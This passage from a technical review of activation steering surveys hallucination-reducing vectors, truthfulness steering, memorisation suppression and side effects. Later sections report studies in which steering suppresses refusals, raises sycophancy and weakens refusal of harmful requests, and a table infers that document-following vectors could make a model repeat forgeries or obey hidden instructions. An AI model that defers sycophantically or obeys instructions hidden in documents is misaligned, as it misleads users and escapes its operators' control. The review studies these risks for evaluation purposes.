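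The difference probably lies in what the vectors do. Billa's push towards a particular answer, such as "Paris", and the logit lens measures exactly that. Nadaf's make the model carry out a task, and the answer then varies with the input. A source-choice vector is more like the second kind, so a poor logit-lens score is not a reason to reject it. The following checks are more direct:

1. **Plot the change in margin for every input.** Use at least 100 cases that played no part in computing the vector, and report the share that moved backwards. With 100 cases, a share of 33% has a margin of error of about 9 points.
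2. **Break that share down.** Compare answer words, the order of options and kinds of fact, since success on colour says little about count. A cluster of failures in one group suggests a confound that the average conceals.
3. **Measure agreement and separation on the new task.** Then repeat the measurement with pairs that have the same change of wording but no conflict between sources. If agreement is just as high, it comes from the wording.
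4. **Compute a native vector as well.** If it works much better than the imported one, use it. If neither works, the problem is probably not transfer.
5. **Compare against vectors for unrelated tasks, scaled to equal length.** Random vectors are too easy to beat.
6. **Change the form of the conflict.** Rephrase the question, replace a single false sentence with a paragraph, and add irrelevant text.
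7. **Swap natural values between matched prompts if the claim is about mechanism.** Someone who only needs the answers to change can skip this step, provided that the other checks cover the inputs the system will actually receive.

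## Steering longer answers towards the image or towards true statements

A question about a strawberry's colour has one right answer and one main competitor, such as "blue" and "red". A photograph can be described accurately in many different ways, and a single description might mention ten objects and get each one right or wrong. Steering also acts on every token the model generates, so a small effect can build up over a hundred words. Errors build up too, because each new word depends on the earlier ones. After writing that a table is set for dinner, a model becomes more likely to add forks and glasses that are not in the picture.

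The length of an answer then affects its score. If each object in a caption has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 40% of ten-object captions will contain an error, compared with 26% of six-object captions. A vector that only shortened captions would therefore seem to make the model more accurate.

### Two tests for invented objects

Object hallucination means naming an object that the picture does not contain. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with human annotations of the picture. Its object-level rate is the share of mentioned objects that are invented, and its caption-level rate is the share of captions with at least one invented object. For example, if four captions mention 20 objects in total and the only two invented objects are in the same caption, the object-level rate is 10% and the caption-level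 rate is 25%.

Neither rate penalises a caption for leaving things out. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore also reports recall, the share of annotated objects that the captions mention. None of the three figures covers colours, positions or objects outside the annotated categories.

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) criticises the caption-based approach as "biased to short captions" and proposes POPE, the yes/no questions about objects that Ortu and colleagues used to check general vision. Half of the questions are about absent objects, which *Nullu* (2024) says can be chosen at random, from common objects, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. POPE removes the effect of caption length, but it does not test whether a model would mention an absent object unprompted.

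### Visual and textual intervention

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, linked some hallucinations to unstable image features. When they added noise to pictures, about 15% of the image encoder's features varied a lot. Averaging the features over many noisy copies reduced hallucination, but it meant running the encoder repeatedly for every picture. Their method, visual and textual intervention (VTI), estimates the effect of averaging once and then adds it as a vector:

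1. Take 50 example pictures. For each one, mask random patches in 50 different ways, average the encoder's activations, and subtract the activation for the intact picture.
2. Find the main direction that these differences share. This is the visual vector.
3. Pair an accurate caption of each picture with a version containing invented objects, written with the help of GPT-3.5. Subtract the language model's last-token activation for the false caption from that for the accurate one, and again keep the main direction. This is the textual vector.
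4. For each new picture, add the visual vector throughout the image encoder and the textual vector at every layer of the language model.

The captions in step 3 may differ in length as well as accuracy. In the pair that Liu and colleagues print, the accurate caption has about 130 words and the false one about 80. The vector might therefore partly represent how far along the caption is, and adding it could make the model stop sooner. One example is weak evidence, but later work found that VTI shortens captions.

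In *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran VTI and compared it with their own method, MESA. MESA trains a small network to alter the image tokens so that the model's predictions resemble those it makes for blurred, masked or scrambled pictures. A second training objective keeps the probabilities of less likely next words close to their original values. The steering vector points from the altered activations to the normal ones.

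| Study | Model | Method | Caption-level CHAIR | Object-level CHAIR | Recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | none | 51.0% | 15.2% | 75.2% | 102.2 |
| | | VTI | 35.8% | 11.1% | 76.8% | 93.8 |
| | InstructBLIP | none | 54.0% | 18.1% | 71.1% | 115.3 |
| | | VTI | 43.4% | 11.8% | 70.1% | 105.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | none | 48.8% | 13.4% | 77.7% | 98.7 |
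| | | VTI | 40.7% | 12.0% | 75.1% | 80.3 |
| | | MESA | 31.0% | 8.6% | 75.8% | 93.5 |
| | Qwen-VL | none | 38.7% | 14.3% | 72.7% | 82.4 |
| | | VTI | 31.4% | 9.3% | 72.3% | 70.1 |
| | | MESA | 29.0% | 8.2% | 72.7% | 83.7 |

### Whether the captions are only shorter

In the rerun, VTI shortened LLaVA-1.5's captions by 19% and Qwen-VL's by 15%. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues fed the same text to LLaVA-1.5 with and without steering and measured how much higher the model scored the best ordinary token than the token that ends the answer. VTI reduced this gap throughout the caption, which made the model more likely to stop early. They conclude that VTI reduces hallucination by ending captions early instead of correcting them.

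That conclusion goes too far. Recall and object-level CHAIR together give a rough count of real and nonexistent objects in the captions, assuming each object appears once. For every 100 annotated objects, unsteered LLaVA-1.5 named about 78, plus 12 that were not in the image. These counts were 75 and 10 with VTI, and 76 and 7 with MESA. VTI therefore removed about 15% of the nonexistent objects but only 3% of the real ones. Ending captions early could have a similar effect if the obvious objects come first and the more speculative ones later, and these counts do not rule this out.

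Comparing captions of similar length is more informative. In Liu and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5, four methods produced captions with average lengths between 92 and 95. Caption-level CHAIR was 47.0% for OPERA, which changes how the model selects words, 43.2% for the visual vector alone, 41.0% for the textual vector alone and 35.8% for both. Length cannot explain these differences. In the rerun, MESA's captions were also longer than VTI's and contained fewer inventions. Shortening probably accounts for part of VTI's benefit, but steering also changes which objects the model mentions. Cutting the unsteered captions to the length of the steered ones and scoring them would test this more directly.

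VTI's results depend heavily on steering strength. For captions, Liu and colleagues used strengths of 0.2 for the visual vector and 0.4 for the textual one, to keep the lengths similar. They used 0.9 for both in their other experiments, including POPE, so one setting can't be expected to reproduce both the POPE and the caption results. *Revis* (2026) reports that VTI cut caption-level CHAIR from 14% to 9% on captions of at most 64 tokens, but greatly reduced general ability.

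A caption can also become vaguer without becoming shorter, for example by describing the atmosphere instead of the contents. Recall falls only if the caption omits annotated objects. On AMBER, a benchmark that also measures how much of a picture a description covers, VTI lowered LLaVA-1.5's coverage from 50.9% to 47.6%, while MESA left it almost unchanged at 50.4%. Nobody has shown whether steered captions keep details such as colours and positions equally well.

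### Choosing a vector for each question

VTI uses the same vectors for every input. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, select one of four truthfulness vectors to suit the question:

1. Sort questions about pictures from two benchmarks, AMBER and SEED, into four groups by meaning.
2. Give the model each question with a right answer and then with a wrong one. Subtract the attention heads' last-token outputs, average within each group, and use principal component analysis to reduce noise.
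3. Compute a separate visual vector by contrasting a clean picture and a list of its objects with a noisy picture and a list of absent objects.
4. For a new question, choose the truthfulness vector whose group is closest in meaning. Add it and the visual vector to the heads where each contrast was largest.

In LLaVA-1.5 7B, this reduced caption-level CHAIR from 51.0% to 30.8% and object-level CHAIR from 15.2% to 11.4%. VTI reached 35.8% and 11.1% in the same comparison. The new method therefore produced fewer captions with errors than VTI, but had a slightly higher error rate per object. This could happen if its captions mention fewer objects, or if its errors are concentrated in fewer captions. Recall and caption length would help distinguish these explanations, but Yin and colleagues do not report either for CHAIR.

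Selecting a vector for each question probably contributes little to this result. Caption tests normally use the same request for every picture, and the method compares only the text, so it would select the same truthfulness vector each time. Selection matters more on MME, a benchmark of varied yes/no questions, where it outperformed a single fixed vector. The reported MME score rises from 565 without steering to 660 with it. However, the unsteered model scores 605 in a later comparison where it, too, always picks the most probable token, so steering itself accounts for about 55 points of the gain.

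Some of the questions used to build the vectors came from AMBER, which was also used as a test, but this overlap does not seem to have inflated the results much. Vectors built from another dataset, PHD, gave an F1 score of 86.9 on AMBER, compared with 87.2 for the original vectors and 71.2 without steering. Gains were smaller in most newer models. Caption-level CHAIR fell from 47.4% to 43.2% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.4% to 26.4% in InternVL3.

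### What an improvement on POPE means

POPE accuracy combines two abilities: saying "yes" to objects that are present and "no" to objects that are absent. Because half the questions concern each kind, the published accuracy and recall determine how often a model says "yes" to an absent object:

false "yes" rate = 1 − 2 × accuracy + recall

The values in the table come from applying this formula to results on MSCOCO photographs, averaged over the three ways of choosing absent objects. "Dynamic" is Yin and colleagues' method.

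| Method | Model | Accuracy | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTI | LLaVA-1.5 | 79.8 → 86.5% | 77 → 82% | 17 → 9% |
| VTI | InstructBLIP | 76.3 → 81.8% | 83 → 86% | 30 → 22% |
| VTI | Qwen-VL | 83.5 → 85.2% | 71 → 78% | 4 → 8% |
| Dynamic | LLaVA-1.5 | 81.4 → 86.8% | 73 → 87% | 10 → 13% |
| Dynamic | Qwen-VL | 83.7 → 87.6% | 73 → 87% | 5 → 12% |

In three of the five rows, steering raised accuracy on a hallucination test but also made the model more likely to claim that an absent object was there. The unsteered models had denied more than a quarter of the objects that were present, and accuracy rose because steering corrected some of these denials. Correcting them is an improvement, but it does not reduce hallucination. VTI did reduce false claims in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP.

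### Vectors from text-only models

Many vision-language models start from a text-only language model, which makes it possible to compute vectors without any pictures. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, did this for two sizes of PaliGemma2 and for Idefics3, with 3 to 10 billion parameters. Their simplest method works as follows:

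1. Write sentences containing a word for the relevant concept, such as "on" for spatial relations or "three" for counting.
2. In the original text-only model, subtract the average activation at the other words from the average at the concept words.
3. Add the result to the vision-language model's image tokens, text tokens or both, choosing the layer and strength on 500 to 600 practice questions.

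Steering raised accuracy on 150 test questions about spatial relations from 76.0 to 83.3% in the smaller PaliGemma2 and from 73.3 to 80.7% in Idefics3, a gain of 11 correct answers for each model. The best of 30 written prompts changed accuracy by −2 to +2 points. Counting accuracy improved by at most 3.3 points on the same benchmark, but Idefics3's rose from 59.8 to 94.0% on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple shapes. The average gain across five additional datasets was 7.6 points.

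These tests use short answers, so they give no evidence about invented objects, recall or detail in captions. Gan and colleagues also show that a vector derived from text can override the image. They showed the larger PaliGemma2 a yellow-orange image and added a "red" vector to the image tokens. As they increased the vector's strength, the model's most probable answer changed to orange and then to red.

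### A direction for true statements

For text, the standard reference is inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed on LLaMA-7B. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions:

1. Pair each question with several true and false answers, giving 5,918 pairs.
2. For every attention head, train a linear classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the head's output at the last token. The best head reached 83.3% accuracy, while many were no better than chance.
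3. Select the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers. For each, subtract the mean output for false answers from the mean for true ones, and scale the difference to length 1 to get a direction v.
4. At every generated token, replace each selected head's output x with x + ασv, where σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along v. The chosen strength was α = 15.

On TruthfulQA, one judge model rates whether an answer is true and another whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score for truth. The main metric is therefore the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. The table gives the results, with informativeness calculated from the main metric and the share of true answers. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions.

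| Model | True | Informative | Product | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 → 49.1% | 97 → 89% | 30.5 → 43.5% | 25.7 → 25.9% |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6% | 99 → 98% | 32.5 → 65.1% | 27.8 → 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6% | 93 → 84% | 51.5 → 74.0% | 33.3 → 38.9% |

The share of uninformative answers rose by about 8 percentage points in LLaMA-7B and 9 in Vicuna. This rise could explain just under half of LLaMA's gain in truthful answers and about a quarter of Vicuna's, but almost none of Alpaca's. Multiple-choice results, where a model cannot refuse to answer, improved much less. ITI thus changed what the models wrote more than which listed answer they assigned the highest probability. Putting worked examples in LLaMA's prompt raised the product of its truthful and informative rates to 49.5%, higher than ITI alone.

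Li, Patel and colleagues also tested the same vectors on three other datasets, scoring the model on whether it ranked the true answer first. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6 to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7 to 40.2% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. Refusals cannot have caused these modest gains, because the model ranked answers instead of writing them.

### Truth and informativeness in newer models

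Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, retested ITI on six instruction-tuned models, with six worked examples in every prompt.

| Model | True | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.7 → 95.7% | 63.0 → 54.9% | 56.7 → 50.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.1 → 94.9% | 79.2 → 72.4% | 68.9 → 68.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.8 → 86.8% | 96.0 → 94.2% | 77.7 → 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.3 → 88.4% | 86.3 → 86.8% | 70.6 → 75.2% |
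| Gemma 2 9B | 85.3 → 86.1% | 73.2 → 90.9% | 58.5 → 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 88.6 → 90.4% | 39.2 → 56.0% | 27.9 → 46.3% |

These models were already truthful by this measure, so ITI had little room to improve that part of the score. Informativeness fell in three models and rose in the other three. In both Gemma models, nearly all of the improvement came from more informative answers, contrary to the hedging objection. Many of the smaller changes are no larger than the variation between test splits.

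Wang and colleagues attribute the decline in Llama 2 to more refusals, but in their own breakdown refusals fell from 36.5 to 30.6% of answers, while uninformative answers of all kinds rose from 37.0 to 45.1%. In Llama 3, refusals fell from 18.7 to 0.3%, yet uninformative answers rose from 20.8 to 27.6%. ITI seems to have replaced refusals with vague or otherwise unhelpful answers, which a count of phrases like "I have no comment" would miss.

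The IDEEA method groups each attention head's true and false activations into clusters, pairs the clusters, and uses the current activation to choose a steering direction. One version raised Llama 2's product score on TruthfulQA to 78.5% by reducing uninformative answers to 15.2%, while the truth rate fell from 93.7% to 92.9%. A higher product score can therefore come entirely from answering more questions.

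Steering along the truthful direction also fails to control some behaviour that seems closely related to truthfulness. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), a user challenges Gemma-3's first answer. Steering along the truthful direction made both the first and second answers more accurate, but did little to stop the model from changing its answer under pressure. Steering along a separate sycophancy direction did reduce those changes.

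### Steering away from memorised passages

A long answer can also come from memory when a model, given the opening of a familiar passage, continues with the original text word for word. This can expose private data or reproduce copyrighted work. In *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) report that steering Gemma away from reciting literary passages suppressed memorised text with minimal loss of performance on other tasks, although there was a trade-off between suppression and fluency.

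That trade-off matters because garbled text also lowers the recitation rate, so a low rate is useful only if the text still reads well. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) proposes a more selective method. It computes one direction for detecting recitation and another for steering away from it, and uses a calibrated gate to control when steering applies. This should change ordinary answers less than constant steering would.

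Both methods target a model's wording more than its knowledge. A model that no longer recites *Hamlet* may still closely paraphrase a scene or answer from memory when asked who killed Polonius. If a vector reduces recitation, that is therefore weak evidence that it would make a model follow a document that contradicts a memorised fact.

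## Side effects on other behaviour

Later layers use the same activations for everything a model does. A vector computed to make the model follow its prompt may therefore also make it wordier, more agreeable or worse at arithmetic.

### Why one push affects several behaviours

Suppose w is a direction of length 1 that represents some other behaviour, such as agreeing with the user. Adding αv to an activation changes its component along w by

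α v · w

Adding a steering vector v, scaled by α, to an activation also moves the activation by α(v · w) along w, a unit vector associated with another behaviour. This shift is zero only if v and w are perpendicular. If v has length 5 and a cosine similarity of 0.3 with w, then v · w = 1.5, so steering at α = 2 moves the activation by 10 along v and by 3 along w.

Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, so the same push would move w by only 0.16. Directions for real behaviours overlap more. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports clear correlations between the directions for personality traits. In an example from *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model to sound nervous also made it more careless, and the effect on carelessness was 18% as large as the effect on nervousness. One possible cause is superposition, the hypothesis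 that models represent more features than their activations have dimensions. The features could not then all be perpendicular, and Bartoszcze and colleagues point out that two interventions applied together might strengthen or cancel each other.

Subtracting from v its component along w may not remove the side effect. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports a test of this correction at every layer. The corrected vector still produced the behaviour it targeted, but it could also still produce the other one. Forcing all the directions apart made steering much weaker in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*. The overlap also depends on the layer. *ORBIT* (2026) reports pairs of directions that are nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

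Removing the overlap can fail because the vector that induces a behaviour need not match the direction that later layers respond to. A two-dimensional example shows the difference:

| | Steering vector | Direction later layers respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour A | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Behaviour B | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

The two steering vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. Adding A's vector raises A by (1, 0) · (1, −1) = 1, but it also raises B by (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1. Adding B's vector raises B by 1 and lowers A by 1. The cosine similarity between the vectors therefore doesn't predict how steering towards A affects B, or how steering towards B affects A.

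Side effects in real models are harder to predict because the later layers are not linear. Suppose a unit in a later MLP block becomes active only when the component along w exceeds 4. Adding 3 to that component leaves the unit inactive on an input that starts at 0 but activates it on an input that starts at 2. So a side effect can be absent from one set of prompts and obvious in another, or appear suddenly as the steering strength increases.

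### How common side effects are

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured the effect of steering each of dozens of behaviours on 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours range from giving examples to showing empathy. The procedure was as follows:

1. Compute a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour and keep it if it reliably changes that behaviour. This left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen.
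2. Find the widest range of strengths, in both directions, at which the text does not become too repetitive and its perplexity rises by no more than 20%.
3. Generate four responses to each of 96 prompts at five strengths within that range.
4. Have a separate language model score every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4, and fit a straight line to the scores as strength increases.

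Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest exceeded one point. These effect sizes measure the change from the strongest negative steering to the strongest positive, so switching steering on would typically cause about half as much change. In a smaller control test, steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the side effects.

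Many vectors made the model either give more examples and explanation or answer more tersely, and this pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance. A source-choice vector with this effect would change how an answer reads even where the facts stayed the same.

Some pairs of behaviours affected each other in opposite directions, as in the two-dimensional example. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where steering each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18 to 26% showed such a reversal. Cosine similarity cannot predict these reversals because it is the same in either order. Ordinary cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23%. A vector's low similarity to the refusal direction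 also did not indicate that refusals would stay the same.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reached a similar conclusion with seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Across 1,176 measurements, the rank correlation between signed cosine similarity and signed side effect was 0.29. It was only 0.04 between their absolute values, so a larger cosine similarity in either direction did not mean a larger side effect.

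Ong and colleagues tried to improve the forecast by using Wv · r, where v is the steering vector and r is a probe for the other behaviour. W is a linear map, learned from unsteered text, that estimates how a change at the steered layer will appear a few layers later. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, this forecast correctly predicted the direction of the side effect in 68 to 78% of cases, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 50 to 58%. However, cosine similarity was right in 66 to 75% of the cases it ranked highest, and the difference was too small to be statistically clear. A forecast of this kind can suggest which side effects to test first, but it is not accurate enough to replace the tests.

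### General ability and fluency

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues computed directions for traits including sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Stronger steering away from these traits tended to lower the models' accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions.

Raj turns this trade-off into a rule for choosing the strength. The rule sets a limit on the loss of accuracy and selects the strength that changes the target behaviour most within that limit. The limit applies to three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). A strength qualifies only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stays within the limit on all three. Raj applied the rule to seven behaviours, in both directions and in four models (56 cases), and then tested each chosen strength on new questions.

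| Permitted loss | Cases with any usable strength | Passed again on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (77%) |

Under the 1-point limit, steering still changed the target behaviour in 23 of the 24 cases, so nearly all the failures came from the accuracy tests. A vector can fail these tests without lowering accuracy by more than a point. For example, if steering turns 3% of 1,500 answers from right to wrong and another 3% from wrong to right, accuracy does not change, but the confidence interval extends about 1.2 points either way, so the vector fails the 1-point limit. Raj acknowledges that the strict limit is sensitive to sample size.

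Steering that passed these tests still impaired other abilities. At the strengths chosen under the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points. Raj used only 64 of the problems, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, so the average is more informative than any single result. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and rose more where steering was stronger.

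*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) found much smaller effects on reasoning, below 2 points on average. It tested reasoning with multiple-choice questions that the model answered in a single token. When a model writes out its working on a mathematics problem, steering can affect many more tokens, and one early mistake can make the final answer wrong. The two studies also used different vectors and strengths, but a multiple-choice test alone is a poor check on a system that writes long answers.

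Steering can also affect fluency at strengths well below the very high ones that make the text collapse. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence score of 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. The steering average covers all trials, so it may include strengths that nobody would choose in practice. At Raj's more cautious settings, most responses ended normally. Only Llama 3.1 8B produced responses that were still running after 4,096 tokens, in 12 of its 72 sets of matched responses.

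The hallucination vector worked in both directions on multiple-choice questions, but steering away from hallucination showed no sign of reducing it in free-form written answers. Raj had a language model rate hallucination in the written answers from 0 to 4. Unsteered answers averaged 1.86, and steering in either direction raised the average to about 2.08. The increase itself is uncertain because there were only 24 prompts per behaviour.

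Factual recall should be tested separately, because a source-choice vector is supposed to control when a model uses its memory without damaging that memory. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), steering Phi-3 Mini with SAE features for refusal lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning. The model did not refuse any of the benchmark questions, so extra refusals cannot explain the drop.

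### Conduct and sycophancy

*SteeringSafety* covers a wider range of behaviours. Siu and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to reduce hallucination and social bias, and in a separate test to suppress refusals. They then measured every other behaviour covered by a collection of 18 datasets. Of the five methods they compared, three use the difference between average activations, and two use the main direction along which activations, or the differences between them, vary. Some methods add the resulting vector to the activations, while others remove or reset the component along it.

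They also rejected settings that changed the model too much on ordinary instructions. They measured this change as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without steering, which is zero when the two are identical, and allowed an average of at most 0.1. If the model originally gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%, changing these to 70% and 30% produces a divergence of 0.12, just above the limit. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled when the target was hallucination or refusal.

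The table gives the typical size of the side effects with the filter, in percentage points, across all methods and the three models. The typical size is the root mean square, so gains and losses do not cancel out.

| Behaviour affected | Steering against hallucination | Steering against bias |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Sycophancy and other social behaviour | 4.2 | 3.7 |
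| Honesty | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Social bias | 2.9 | target |
| Hallucination | target | 2.2 |
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Suppressing refusals had the largest effect on social behaviour, about 13 points, and made the models more sycophantic. Averages can also hide serious individual cases. For example, Siu and colleagues found that steering for an unrelated purpose can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

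They calculate that harmful changes account for 84% of the total side effects. The calculation squares each change, so a few large ones dominate the total. By simple count, 52% of the changes were harmful, 35% were beneficial and the rest were zero. The harmful changes also tended to be larger than the beneficial ones.

The social-behaviour results are also less precise than the others. The sycophancy test has only 110 prompts, so a single rate has a margin of error of up to 9 percentage points. GPT-4o judged the responses, and in earlier work its agreement with human annotators averaged 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Siu and colleagues advise treating these results as trends.

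Steering against hallucination shifted political opinions in opposite directions in different models, from 28 points to the left to 25 points to the right. The score compares a model's probabilities of agreeing with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement instead of using its written answers, because Gemma and Llama often wrote neither of the permitted answers. The shifts may therefore overstate how much the models' written opinions would change.

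Two results show that steering can unintentionally change how a model treats its sources. Siu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B to make fewer false claims when answering from memory. A vector based on the main direction of variation also made the model more faithful to supplied text, but one based on average differences made it less faithful. In Qwen-2.5-7B, steering against bias sharply reduced the model's ability to notice that a supplied text contradicted itself, even when a gate decided which prompts to steer.

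### Bias in an earlier study of feature steering

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early systematic test of side effects in a large commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers adjusted 29 SAE features related to social bias and political views, each at strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

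Steering had side effects within the safe range too. One feature was active in discussions of gender bias. Raising it from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%, although the feature was not especially active in text about age. Steering with a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while steering with a feature for immigration changed it by only 3.9%.

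The researchers had labelled the features by the text that activates them, and the results show that these labels are a poor guide to what the features do when amplified. The same caution applies to an SAE feature labelled "context" or "memory". A feature for considering multiple perspectives had the beneficial side effect of reducing bias in nine categories without a noticeable loss of accuracy. The researchers estimated each answer from ten samples, so the smaller differences are noisy.

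### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Few studies seem to have directly measured how steering affects calibration. The closest result here is from Ong and colleagues, who found that several vectors changed how often a model disclosed uncertainty. But a model can express more doubt without becoming better calibrated.

If steering adds a constant to every margin, it makes the model more confident without giving it more evidence. Suppose a blurred photograph leaves a model undecided between "red" and "blue", so the margin is 0 and each answer has a probability of 50%. Steering towards the image adds 4 to the margin, which raises the probability of "blue" to 98%. The photograph is no clearer than before, so if the model's original uncertainty was justified, "blue" is still right only half the time. Real vectors do not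 change every margin equally, so the size of this effect has to be measured experimentally.

### Use of the image

Steering a vision-language model at its text positions could weaken the influence of the picture. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about refusals in *Steering to Say No*. They train a small network to adjust the activations of models such as LLaVA-1.5 so that they decline questions outside a permitted subject. They argue that steering the later text positions strongly can override visual information, so the model bases its refusal on the wording of the question even when the decision should depend on the picture.

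Yang and colleagues give this as their reason for adding a visual component to the method, not as a measured loss of vision. The component leaves out the question and compares activations for pictures that call for a refusal with activations for pictures that do not. It then trains the network to shift activations in a similar direction. Yang and colleagues did measure how often the steered model refused permitted questions. It refused 97% of them without a safeguard for such questions and 0.5% with the safeguard. With the safeguard, it still refused 95% of the questions it was meant to decline.

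Evidence from steering source choice is mixed. Using PvP to steer Qwen2-VL towards memory reduced its attention to the image, which could impair any task that depends on the image. Ortu and colleagues' head rescaling also reduced attention to the image but did not impair simple object recognition.

### Measured harm and inferred risk in source choice

Most studies of source choice have measured little beyond the answers that steering was meant to change. Ortu and colleagues also tested object recognition, Farahani and colleagues measured fluency, and Lou and colleagues tested related tasks such as using retrieved documents. There appear to be no published figures on sycophancy, calibration, social bias or refusals for PvP, SpARE, or the single directions learned by Minder and colleagues and by Li and colleagues.

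*SteeringSafety* comes closest to testing the side effects of steering a model's choice between supplied text and memory. It uses a vector for faithfulness to supplied text, but only about a fifth of the training examples have passages that contradict the model's memory, where the model should answer from the passage. The rest either contain contradictions that the model should point out or lack the answer, so the model should abstain. The vector caused large changes in bias and political opinion in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, especially without the KL filter. A vector for source choice alone could have smaller or different effects.

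The table separates what researchers have measured from what the measurements only suggest.

| Concern | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating false documents | SpARE made Llama-3 8B follow false passages more often | The model would also accept longer forgeries, or obey instructions hidden in a document |
| Rejecting corrections | Steering the other way, SpARE made the same model answer from memory more often | The model would also reject true updates |
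| Neglecting pictures | Attention to the image fell, but simple object recognition survived in another method | Reading charts, labels and small objects would suffer |
| Overconfidence | No direct figures for source-choice vectors | Confidence would rise more than accuracy |
| Sycophancy | Vectors for other behaviours changed it | A vector towards the prompt would make the model defer to the user |

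These tests count repeating a false passage as success, but the same behaviour becomes harmful when the same setting is used on documents that nobody has checked. The tests used short passages with one false name, so it is an inference that steering would also make a model repeat a convincing forgery. The inference is plausible because the vector is applied in the same way to both.

The link to sycophancy is weaker. A user's opinion and a reference document are both text in the prompt, so a vector that increases reliance on that text might also increase agreement with the user, but it might not if the model represents the two differently. An easy way to test this would be to add an incorrect user opinion to ordinary factual questions.

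### A test plan for side effects

The following plan is for a model of about 8 billion parameters that answers questions from supplied documents and is steered to follow them. It combines the selection rule from Raj with the strength range used by Ong and colleagues. Its tests follow *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), which distinguishes effects on general ability, effects on behaviour close to the target, and effects that appear only under unusual or hostile inputs. The paper reports that most earlier studies either tested only general ability or did not test for side effects at all.

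First, set the tests and limits before running any steered model:

| What to measure | Test | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | multiple-choice questions with no document | 3-point loss |
| Reasoning | mathematics problems with written working | 3-point loss |
| Fluency | perplexity and share of unfinished answers | 20% rise in perplexity, no clear rise in unfinished answers |
| Judgement about documents | passages that contradict themselves or lack the answer | 3-point loss |
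| Sycophancy | factual questions with a wrong opinion from the user | 3-point rise |
| Calibration | gap between confidence and accuracy | 3-point rise |
| Refusals | harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them | no clear change in either |
| Hostile inputs | the document tests again, with misleading or irrelevant text added | 3-point loss |

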